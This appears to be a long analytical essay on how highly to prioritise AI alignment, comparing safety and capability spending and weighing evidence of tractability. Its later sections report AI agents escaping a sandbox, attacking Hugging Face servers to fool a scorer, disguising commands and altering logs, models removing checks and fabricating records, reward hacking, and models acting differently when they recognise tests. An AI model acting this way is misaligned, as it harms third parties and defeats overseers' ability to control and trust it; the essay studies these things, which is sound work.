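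Some of what made the Montreal Protocol possible is also true of AI. A few companies build the most advanced AI, just as a few made most of the CFCs. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Governments could restrict trade in AI chips in a similar way, because very few factories can make the best ones. The chemical company DuPont resisted regulation for years but supported international limits from 1986, when rules looked likely and it had a chance to sell substitutes. AI companies might likewise prefer following rules that bind everyone to holding back alone.

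The differences are larger. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and save it about $1.4 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country joined in, so the United States did not need to trust others to act. A country that gave up advanced AI alone would lose the benefits and still be exposed to everyone else's mistakes. CFCs also had substitutes that did the same job, while nobody yet has a superintelligence known to be safe. Ozone loss was gradual and measurable, so governments could start with a weak treaty and tighten it, but they may not get the chance to revise a treaty on superintelligence after the first serious failure.

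Preparation for pandemics since Covid has been much less encouraging. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years. The WHO and the World Bank calculated that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year in international funding to prepare for the next one, but a new Pandemic Fund began with about $2 billion in total. In 2021 the White House proposed a $65 billion programme to prepare the United States, but Congress never funded most of it. Governments spent more than three years negotiating a pandemic agreement and adopted it in May 2025 without the United States. They postponed one of its most contested parts, which covers how countries would share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them.

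The response to Covid bears on the hope that a small AI disaster would frighten people into preventing a large one. Covid was a far bigger warning than anything AI has produced, scientists broadly agreed about the danger of another pandemic, and many of the remedies were cheap compared with the damage, yet attention faded. This was probably mainly because successful prevention is invisible and the worst events are rare, both of which are also true of AI. But new pathogens can appear almost anywhere, whereas regulators who want to inspect the most advanced AI know roughly where to find it.

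Governments responded quickly once Covid was killing people, and companies had effective vaccines within a year, so institutions that prepare badly can still respond well to an emergency. This is reassuring about AI failures that people can survive and contain, but a good emergency response would not help after a failure that permanently disempowered them.

### Commercial pressure to behave well

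A company that sells dangerous products loses customers, which gives AI developers a reason for caution that the race model leaves out. An agent that goes beyond its instructions might delete a client's files or break into someone else's network. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which probably hurt sales. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra would make sense even for a company that cared only about profit.

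Commercial pressure does less to prevent rare and enormous harms, partly because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a $1 trillion company releases a system with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the owners' expected loss is only $10 billion. If the release would earn them $20 billion, they can expect to profit from it even though the world's expected net loss is $80 billion. Compulsory insurance could correct this for damage that insurers are able to pay for, but not for human extinction, because no insurer could pay out afterward.

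### An argument that fits almost any problem

People can find externalities, missing information and failed coordination wherever they look for them. These help to explain climate change, overuse of antibiotics and bad hospital food. Yudkowsky himself warned careless readers, "You will detect inadequacy every time you go looking for it". He adds that there is only so much failure to explain, so the proposed causes have to compete with one another.

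One competing explanation for the weak response to AI is that many officials think the danger is small. A low estimate would not by itself justify a small response, though an official could still argue that nothing useful can be done. On the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100, about 1.3 million Americans now alive would die in expectation, without adjusting for those who would have died of something else first. US transport regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so removing a hundredth of the risk would be worth about $170 billion to the United States alone.

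A theory of inadequacy should also make predictions that might turn out false. The strict version predicted that no company would give up a release or pause its training unless forced to, but OpenAI did both. A milder version predicts that companies will respond to visible incidents for as long as they can, and will avoid binding commitments when a rival is close behind. Anthropic's new policy and OpenAI's eleven-day pause fit this version very well. If the leading developers kept binding limits while a competitor was catching up, that would count against it.

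Even if the milder version of the claim is true, it can't show that alignment is a greater problem than other neglected ones. Malaria still kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, mostly young children in Africa, although a bed net costs only a few dollars. The people who could pay for more nets aren't the ones who suffer without them, so institutions are failing there too, even though the remedy is already well known.

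## Spending on safety and on capability, and what parity would show

Someone choosing between giving a million dollars to fight malaria and giving it to prevent misaligned AI needs to know how much good the money would do in each case, not just which problem institutions neglect. Effective altruists usually estimate this by multiplying a problem's scale, tractability and neglectedness.

### The good that an extra dollar does

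The formula is

good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % more resources) × (% more resources / extra dollar).

The fractions on the right are scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The percentages cancel, which leaves the good done per extra dollar.

Suppose that solving a problem completely would save a million lives, and that 1% more resources would solve another 0.1% of it, saving 1,000 lives. If people already spend $10 million on the problem, 1% more is $100,000. If they already spend $1 billion, it is $10 million. The problem is just as large and just as tractable, but each extra dollar does a hundredth as much good in the second case.

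A problem that nobody works on may still be a poor use of money. People may have left it alone because it is hopeless, in which case its tractability is close to zero, and so is the product of its scale, neglectedness and tractability.

### Money and people in AI safety

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. Donors alone now give many times more. These are the estimates in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for people looking for grants:

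| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Six smaller funders | 16–29 | 50–63 |
| Total | about 550 | about 1,800 |

Many of these figures are guesses. Longview's 2026 figure is double what it moved in the first half of the year. A few grants are counted twice because one funder gave through another. Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure covers only the grants it has made public. The OpenAI Foundation's money is for biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI's effects on young people and the safety of AI models, so much of it may be unrelated to alignment.

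The table leaves out government spending. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the largest government bodies of its kind, has put its funding at £66 million a year, and the US Congress gave the institute's American counterpart up to $10 million in 2024. The table also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. This could be the largest omission, since the companies employ many of the best-known alignment researchers and rarely publish what they spend on them.

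About 1,100 people worked full time at AI safety organisations in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 did policy, advocacy and similar work. The count excludes university researchers who do the same work without calling it AI safety, and many Chinese groups, but it includes some people at broad institutes who mostly study other subjects.

It is also out of date. It counts only 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, but on 30 November 2026 the company said it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, having already moved dozens (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Some of them will work on alignment, and others on security, monitoring and safeguards. Security work that stops hackers from stealing a model is worthwhile, but it doesn't change the model's goals.

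### Capability spending and the different ratios

Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before. That is about 400 times what donors expect to give to AI safety. *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* made an earlier comparison, when four technology companies were spending $235 billion a year on infrastructure and AI safety received $100 million to $200 million. The ratio was then more than 1,000 to 1, so safety funding has since grown faster than capability spending, although the gap in dollars has widened greatly.

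The $725 billion is a poor measure of spending on capability. It omits researchers' salaries and everything Chinese companies spend, but includes Amazon's warehouses and the data centres that businesses rent for ordinary computing. Many AI chips aren't used by the leading developers either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. They used much of that power to answer customers' questions, which doesn't make the next model more capable.

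The ratio is very different when measured by computing power. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of Anthropic's computing for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July 2026, as did about 12% of the computing for research that AI itself carried out. The table compares several possible measures. The second row assumes a tenth of the capital spending goes towards more capable AI, and the last row assumes 10,000 people worldwide work on making the most advanced systems more capable.

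| Measure | Safety | Capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations and all capital spending, 2026 | $1.8 billion | $725 billion | 400 to 1 |
| Donations and a tenth of capital spending | $1.8 billion | $72.5 billion | 40 to 1 |
| Anthropic's research computing | 6% | 94% | 16 to 1 |
| Anthropic's computing for research done by AI | 12% | 88% | 7 to 1 |
| Technical researchers | 600 | 10,000 | 17 to 1 |

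Anthropic may well be more careful than its competitors, so its figures may not be typical. Measuring effort by computing power also understates safety work that depends mostly on people, as Anthropic acknowledges in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. For example, a researcher who spends a month thinking about how a system might deceive its testers uses almost no computing power.

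Some research improves both safety and capability. A method that makes an agent reliably follow instructions also makes it safer and easier to sell. Anthropic counted computing that helped both equally as capability, so it calls its 6% figure for safety conservative. If another 20% of its research computing helped both equally, counting that as safety would raise the share to 26% and change the ratio of capability to safety from 16 to 1 to about 3 to 1, even though the research would be the same.

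### What parity would show

Whether the next dollar should go to AI safety or to pandemic prevention depends on what it would achieve in each, and spending on AI capability affects that only indirectly. Equal spending on safety and capability is therefore the wrong test of whether alignment should remain the top priority, though some people would use it.

A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of resources buys the same amount of progress. If people have spent R on a problem, their progress is k × ln R, where k measures tractability. An extra dollar then adds k/R. With S for the problem's scale, the good done by the extra dollar is

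S × k / R.

Ord thinks the existential risk from misaligned AI is three times that from engineered pandemics. If the two problems are equally tractable, the next dollar does the same good in both when

R for AI = 3 × R for pandemics.

AI therefore loses its marginal priority once spending on AI safety exceeds three times spending on preventing engineered pandemics. With AI safety spending at $1.8 billion a year, AI keeps its priority only if the world spends more than $600 million a year on preventing engineered pandemics. Governments spend much more than that on public health in general, but perhaps not on measures that would stop the worst engineered pathogens. Depending on which programmes count, AI could therefore already have lost its priority over pandemics by 2026, even though the $725 billion is 400 times as large as the donations. If safety spending ever reached $725 billion, AI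 could keep its priority only if spending on preventing engineered pandemics exceeded $240 billion.

The superforecasters' extinction estimates make a stronger case for AI as the greatest problem, although they consider extinction much less likely. They think AI is 38 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause it, so AI would keep its lead until spending on AI safety was 38 times spending on pandemic prevention. If pandemic prevention received $600 million, AI safety would have to receive about $23 billion, still only 3% of the capital spending.

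Logarithmic returns are only an assumption. *Should you increase AI alignment funding* uses a rough rule in which twice as many trained researchers make 1.4 times as much progress, so progress grows with the square root of their number. If the same rule holds for money spent on either problem, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the square root of spending. AI then keeps its lead over pandemics until its spending is nine times as large, since √9 is 3. Changing the assumption makes a big practical difference, but with $600 million spent on pandemics, the limit is $5.4 billion, still far below parity with spending on capability.

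If the industry spent as much on safety as on capability, it could hardly be ignoring the danger, and the charge that its institutions are structurally inadequate would be much weaker. But it could also reach parity by cutting capability spending to $1.8 billion, which would leave safety researchers with the same amount of money as before. They would probably have much more time to do their work, and that could matter more than the ratio.

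Moving $1 billion from the companies' capital spending to safety would cut capital spending by 0.14% and increase safety spending by more than half. So people who want to shift resources should expect most of the benefit to come from more safety work, and very little from slower progress in AI.

A lab can also give safety research computing power that would otherwise go to customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving computing from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, the same policy cuts it to 14%. Among the policies Gan tested, those that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. These numbers depend on how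 quickly safety research is assumed to reduce the danger, which nobody has measured. But they illustrate how a lab could do much more for safety without taking any computing from capability research, and still leave a very large risk.

### Why parity might be too little

The calculation comparing alignment with pandemics assumes that spending produces progress at a predictable rate, which may stop being true long before anyone solves alignment. Nobody knows how much work alignment needs. It could take a millionth of the work that goes into capability, or twice as much.

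Some research has to happen in sequence. Suppose a method for detecting hidden goals needs six one-year experiments, each designed from the results of the last. With unlimited money, a laboratory could run many versions of each experiment at once, but it would still need six years. If advanced AI arrives in four years, the method will be late even with parity in spending.

*Should you increase AI alignment funding* uses its rough rule to compare time with money. If regulation doubled the time before superintelligence, each alignment researcher could do twice as much work, and there would be time to train twice as many researchers. The first effect would double progress and the second would multiply it by 1.4, making it 2.8 times as great overall. Achieving this with money alone would require eight times as many researchers, which the essay equates with raising annual spending from $0.2 billion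 to $1.6 billion.

Donors expect to give more than $1.6 billion in 2026, but the number of researchers has not grown eightfold. The number of technical safety researchers has grown by about 21% a year. If the whole field grew that fast while donations rose from $550 million to $1.8 billion, donations per person would rise from about $500,000 to $1.4 million. Some of the extra money could usefully pay for computing power, but some might just raise salaries or fund weaker projects. New researchers need experienced ones to train them, and more funding can't quickly produce experienced people. AI systems that do research could relieve the shortage if people can trust their results.

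Companies could also reach parity without doing any more for safety. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on capability and $100 million on safety. It could move $4.95 billion of product testing, customer support and ordinary security from the capability budget to the safety budget, then announce that it had achieved parity. The safety budget might cover both stopping a chatbot from swearing and finding out whether a system would resist being shut down. An outside auditor could catch crude relabelling, but would find it harder to classify work that serves both safety and capability.

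### The one-third proposal and OpenAI's 20%

The best-known target for safety spending is below parity. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, or at least one dollar for every two spent on other AI research. The money would fund work such as overseeing systems more capable than people, understanding how models reach their answers, and testing for dangerous abilities.

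The proposal sensibly applies to research budgets, so a company's spending on data centres for its customers wouldn't count. Anthropic would still have to increase its share of research computing more than fivefold, from 6% to a third. But "safety and ethical use" is much broader than alignment, so a company could comply by spending heavily on privacy or fairness. The fraction is also a judgement about what would be proportionate, not a calculation, so there is no particular reason to think alignment would stop being a priority once companies reached it.

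OpenAI made a more specific promise in July 2023. It set up a team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to align superintelligence. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Because this amount was fixed, it would be 2% of the total if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI had published no timetable for handing over the computing power, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was keeping its promise until people left.

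In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The percentage is the same as in the earlier pledge, but the two are unrelated. The monitoring is meant to catch agents that misbehave now, while the 2023 team was supposed to find out how to align systems that didn't exist yet. OpenAI seems more willing to pay for safety when its agents have just attacked another company.

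### How much a whole society should spend

The comparison with pandemics is about how to divide a fixed budget among dangers, but a country can also spend more on all of them by consuming less. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones estimates how much consumption Americans should give up to reduce the risk from AI.

He starts from Covid, which killed about 0.3% of Americans. The country gave up nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) through reduced economic activity during the pandemic. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than a year's GDP per person, which was about $85,000.

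In the model, a typical person decides how much income to consume and how much to spend on safety. The risk comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and the person places no value on future generations. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here δ is the risk that remains, and η is the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1%. V is the value of the person's remaining life in years of consumption. If that value is $10 million, V is about 180, because an average American consumes $56,000 a year. If δ is 1% and η is only 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

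For the full calculation, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, that money can remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If g is total spending in years of GDP, the remaining risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^g.

The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level of spending is 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. Caring about one future generation as large as the present one raises the best level to 29.5%.

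Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including initial risks from zero to 2%. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. In 65% it was at least 1%, which for the United States is about $290 billion a year, or 160 times what donors expect to give in 2026. Since 8.1% of U.S. GDP is more than three times the $725 billion, even parity would be far too little on these results.

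However, the baseline fails its own cost-benefit test. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The error seems to be that the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts only one of the ten years of spending. With all ten years counted, the first dollar buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best level of spending in the baseline is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%, and spending 15.8% of GDP is justified only if the risk is at least 10%.

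This correction makes the result depend much more on how dangerous AI is. A superforecaster who puts extinction from AI at 0.38% by 2100 would spend nothing on safety under Jones's other baseline assumptions, while someone who expects a 10% risk within ten years would spend trillions.

Present spending may still be too low. Jones assumes that spending a year of US GDP, about $29 trillion, would reduce the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. The first few billion dollars could be far more effective per dollar. If a life is valued at $10 million, a $10 billion programme has to save 1,000 American lives in expectation to pay for itself. With 340 million Americans at risk, it would do so by cutting the chance of extinction by 0.0003 percentage points, or about one part in 3,400 of a 1% risk.

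Other economists and philosophers find present spending too low. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to distant generations. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare possible futures with advanced AI and conclude that the world is investing alarmingly little in safety and alignment, even if catastrophe is unlikely. Both arguments depend on the spending reducing the risk. If a $10 billion alignment programme cut a 1% risk by only one part in 10,000, the benefit to Americans would be worth about a third of the cost.

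## What evidence would show that alignment is tractable

Whether a $10 billion alignment programme is worth its cost depends on tractability, or how much progress extra effort would produce. An easy problem may not be tractable in this sense, because extra work would achieve almost nothing if AI systems would end up aligned anyway.

### Easy, solvable or hopeless

People often confuse three findings: alignment might happen without special effort, effort might solve it, or no amount of effort might solve it. This table gives made-up chances of success in each case.

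| Case | Success with present effort | Success with twice the effort | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: it happens anyway | 98% | 99% | 1 |
| Solvable: effort solves it | 40% | 55% | 15 |
| Hopeless: no effort solves it | 1% | 1.5% | 0.5 |

Doubling the effort adds very little to humanity's chances if alignment is either easy or nearly hopeless. It halves an already small chance of failure in the easy case and raises a tiny chance of success by half in the nearly hopeless one. Extra work does by far the most good when the difficulty is somewhere in between.

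Good news about alignment can therefore raise or lower its priority. Someone who thought alignment was hopeless should value extra work on it 30 times as highly after learning that it is solvable, while someone who already thought it was solvable should value extra work a fifteenth as highly after learning that it is easy.

Most people aren't sure which case they are in. If they think all three equally likely, they should expect doubled effort to add 5.5 points. Ruling out the hopeless case raises that to 8 points, and ruling out the easy case instead raises it to 7.75. Good and bad news can both make alignment a higher priority by making it more likely that effort matters.

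The essay *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes an AI safety researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would come by default. Others kept telling the researcher to work on alignment anyway, because of the remaining 1% chance that it wouldn't. The essay objects that a top priority had arguably become 100 times less important, and that people should feel free to work on other things, such as how society uses AI responsibly. One reader replied that alignment by default is a minority opinion and that nobody knows how hard alignment is. The author agreed that people should be less than 99% certain.

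That uncertainty matters a lot. By the table's numbers, someone who is 90% sure that alignment is easy, and otherwise thinks it solvable, should still expect doubled effort to add 2.4 points. That is about a sixth of the gain in the solvable case, so the priority falls substantially, but by far less than a hundredfold.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) set out three groups of scenarios. In the optimistic ones, existing techniques were largely sufficient for alignment, and the main dangers were misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe was plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort could prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, people couldn't control a system broadly more capable than themselves, so they must not build it.

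Anthropic's plan for the pessimistic scenarios was to gather evidence that safety techniques don't work and to sound the alarm. Learning that alignment is hopeless would make alignment research less valuable but stopping AI development far more valuable. Anthropic also warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems existed.

### Observations that would tell the cases apart

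Because of that warning, good behaviour from today's chatbots is weak evidence. Better evidence would be a result that is much more likely in one case than in the others. The concerned forecasters in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* thought an accepted theoretical solution would reassure them most. Nobody had one in late 2026, so the evidence has to come from observing AI systems.

It would be encouraging if the same methods kept working as models grew, because developers who need a new method for each generation may not have one in time for superintelligence. Training methods that AI agents devised for small models in August 2026 also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most advanced models, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra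 and Sol*, the blogger thezvi expects tests to become more misleading and alignment to get harder, and so takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. That may be right, but methods that kept working would also produce steady scores.

Researchers would also be in a stronger position if they could predict problems in time to prepare for them. Their record is mixed. They have known for a decade that systems may find unintended ways to earn a reward, which they call reward hacking. An early example was a program that circled a boat-racing course collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. But researchers have been much worse at predicting details. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, was initially wrong about five of its basic features, including its scale and the agents' goals. In November, a blogger wrote about models that keep cheating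 in obvious tests, and four days later found a new model that mostly did not.

Successful predictions can also be evidence against tractability. They support the theory behind them, and some theories that predicted reward hacking and power-seeking imply that alignment is extremely hard.

Audits would give stronger evidence if they reliably found flaws planted on purpose, because researchers would know how many the auditors missed. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored it and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that looked for this hidden objective found it. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. The result is promising, but it involved only one model with one planted flaw.

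OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes audits that search for flaws nobody deliberately planted. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the auditing agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and made up records without telling the user. These findings were useful, but nobody knows how many similar problems the audits missed.

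Finally, researchers could explain what happens inside a model and check the explanation. If they think a pattern of internal activity makes a model flatter its users, they can change the pattern and see whether the flattery stops. In Anthropic's August study, AI agents weakened such patterns to get more honest answers, then trained the model on those answers. Anthropic also uses tools to search a model's internal activity for signs that it represents its situation as a test. These tools can pick out particular states, but they don't yet give a full account of a model's goals.

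### Alignment research by AI

Anthropic's August study is the most favourable recent evidence. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, asked whether AI agents could do alignment research themselves. They chose ten faults, including deception, power-seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). For each fault, the experiment worked like this:

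1. Four AI agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Five more agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a way to train a small model out of the fault. They had to describe the method before seeing any results.
3. A separate AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying a stronger model's answers.
4. Each agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five tests.
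5. The agents read each other's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. Chen and colleagues combined these scores using a geometric mean, so a poor result on any one test lowered the overall score more than it would in an ordinary average. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests would score 43% overall, rather than 63%.

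Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

The agents also did better than 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to suggest methods for seven of the faults. On deception, the AI methods closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the average human proposal. But Anthropic puts Claude's best method only 20% ahead of the best human proposal. The researchers also couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault and kept the best, which favours lucky results. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

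The difference in cost may matter more. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training. Agents that began with a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. For faults that people can measure well, AI could make alignment much more tractable by lowering the cost of progress.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, its best attempt had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is a rough model of how people might align superintelligence, by having an AI they trust align a slightly stronger one. However, the two models scored almost the same on an index of general capability (156 and 158). Sonnet 5 also trained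 the model specifically to do well in the type of audit that produced the 65% and 72% figures, so the near-tie is less impressive than it looks.

Some methods may have done damage that the experiment couldn't confirm. The small models got worse at following precise instructions after training for each of the ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed because the check had too few test questions to reliably detect drops of that size.

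The monitor also found that the agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most of these attempts involved rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and none produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as the best. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

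*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes running experiments, improving particular AI systems, and conceptual research on what alignment should aim for and how to measure it. Chen's agents ran experiments and improved systems, but people had already done the conceptual work of deciding what counted as a fault and how to score it. A mistake in conceptual research would be harder to catch, because no benchmark would reveal it.

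*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, came closer to the problem of superintelligence. It had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, much as people would have to supervise AI more intelligent than themselves. The agents outperformed human researchers at this as well.

Even so, alignment could fall behind capabilities. Chen and colleagues point out that harder faults may appear only when an agent works for days, so researchers would need many long runs to observe them. Developers can usually measure improvements in capability more quickly.

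Developers' own risk ratings are weaker evidence. Companies publish a system card describing each major model's abilities and dangers. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 rates the risk from misalignment as low. thezvi tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but calls such judgements "a function of vibes". A model could also earn a low rating without being aligned, because it is too weak to do much harm or because people watch it closely.

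### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to find hidden text called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents on separate computers with no general internet access, and with fewer safeguards than it uses for customers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the trouble began two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent left a message for other agents in an internal store of software packages during training. Other agents found ways to reach the internet through the same store. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with the store's failure in early July didn't understand what it meant. They rebuilt the store, which happened to delete the messages, and on 8 July the agents made a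 new message board.

Within four hours, the agents had worked out how to find any flag without doing the task. They then reasoned that the automatic scorer might reject answers they had got by cheating. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. They ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and took some private data. The attack didn't improve their results, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had found the flag.

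Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents disguised one command as another. Agents also tried to alter the records of their actions, though the investigators didn't see them succeed. The agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

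One reader of Cotra's account asked why OpenAI hadn't used computers with no connection to anything else. That would have stopped the agents from reaching Hugging Face, but it wouldn't have changed what they were trying to do. OpenAI found that unauthorised messages and attempts to get around technical limits had become more common during training, and that rewards had reinforced some of this behaviour. So ordinary training can make a system less aligned without its developers noticing, which is strong evidence against the easy case.

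The incident is less clear evidence that alignment is hopeless, because OpenAI identified several causes that developers can work on. For example, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. One agent paused for fear of doing unauthorised harm, but another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. Training agents to give up on impossible tasks and to distrust orders from each other might prevent many such failures.

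Nobody outside OpenAI has shown that the repairs work, because the investigators' agreement with the company excluded that question. The model OpenAI shelved in September suggests the problem persisted.

Cotra draws a much more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Cotra thinks the incident was more than halfway from the reward hacks known six months earlier to a full AI takeover, which would begin with agents taking control of the company that made them. In August, Cotra expected that within six months agents would be able to keep a hidden presence inside an AI company. Such agents might conceal their actions much better, so Cotra fears the incident could be the last clear warning.

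Another reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that hiding information and influencing the scorer helped them do so. That isn't very reassuring, because instrumental convergence works the same way. But it suggests that alignment researchers could change how far a system will go to finish its work.

Testing agents one at a time may miss misalignment that appears when they work in teams. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced better solutions than single agents but were less aligned.

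### Models that recognise tests

Most of what researchers know about alignment comes from tests, and models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. OpenAI says this ability grows with each generation. Stronger models notice invented data or small inconsistencies in their tools, so a test that seemed realistic to one model may look artificial to the next.

Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, the model's internal activity linked a belief that it was being tested to a choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether this made Mythos behave better or worse, so readers can't tell how far to discount the results.

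In one small experiment, telling a model that it was being tested made it behave much better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated 34% of the time. With an added line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, it cheated 7% of the time. The same line barely affected the previous version, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. These results are tentative, since peralice spent only a couple of days on the work.

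On peralice's wider set of tests, Fable 5.2's cheating rate averaged about 10%, a third of the next-best model's. It seemed so honest at first that Anthropic might have solved simple reward hacking. But a closer look showed that it had made false claims about what its solutions did, and it also exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming task. In 2023, Anthropic warned about mistakes like this on a much larger scale.

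Test awareness can also make models look worse than they are. A November study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, described by Infobae, compared how well six models heeded warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. References to being tested appeared in their reasoning 57% to 84% of the time in the test, but only 5% to 24% in real use.

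The models' success depended most on how they interpreted the test's purpose. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly interpreted it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they interpreted it as a test of ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the material, possibly because they mistook genuine warnings for an attack. Hsu and Arnesen caution that their matches between tests and real cases are approximate, but the result suggests that researchers can't assume models behave worse in real cases than in tests.

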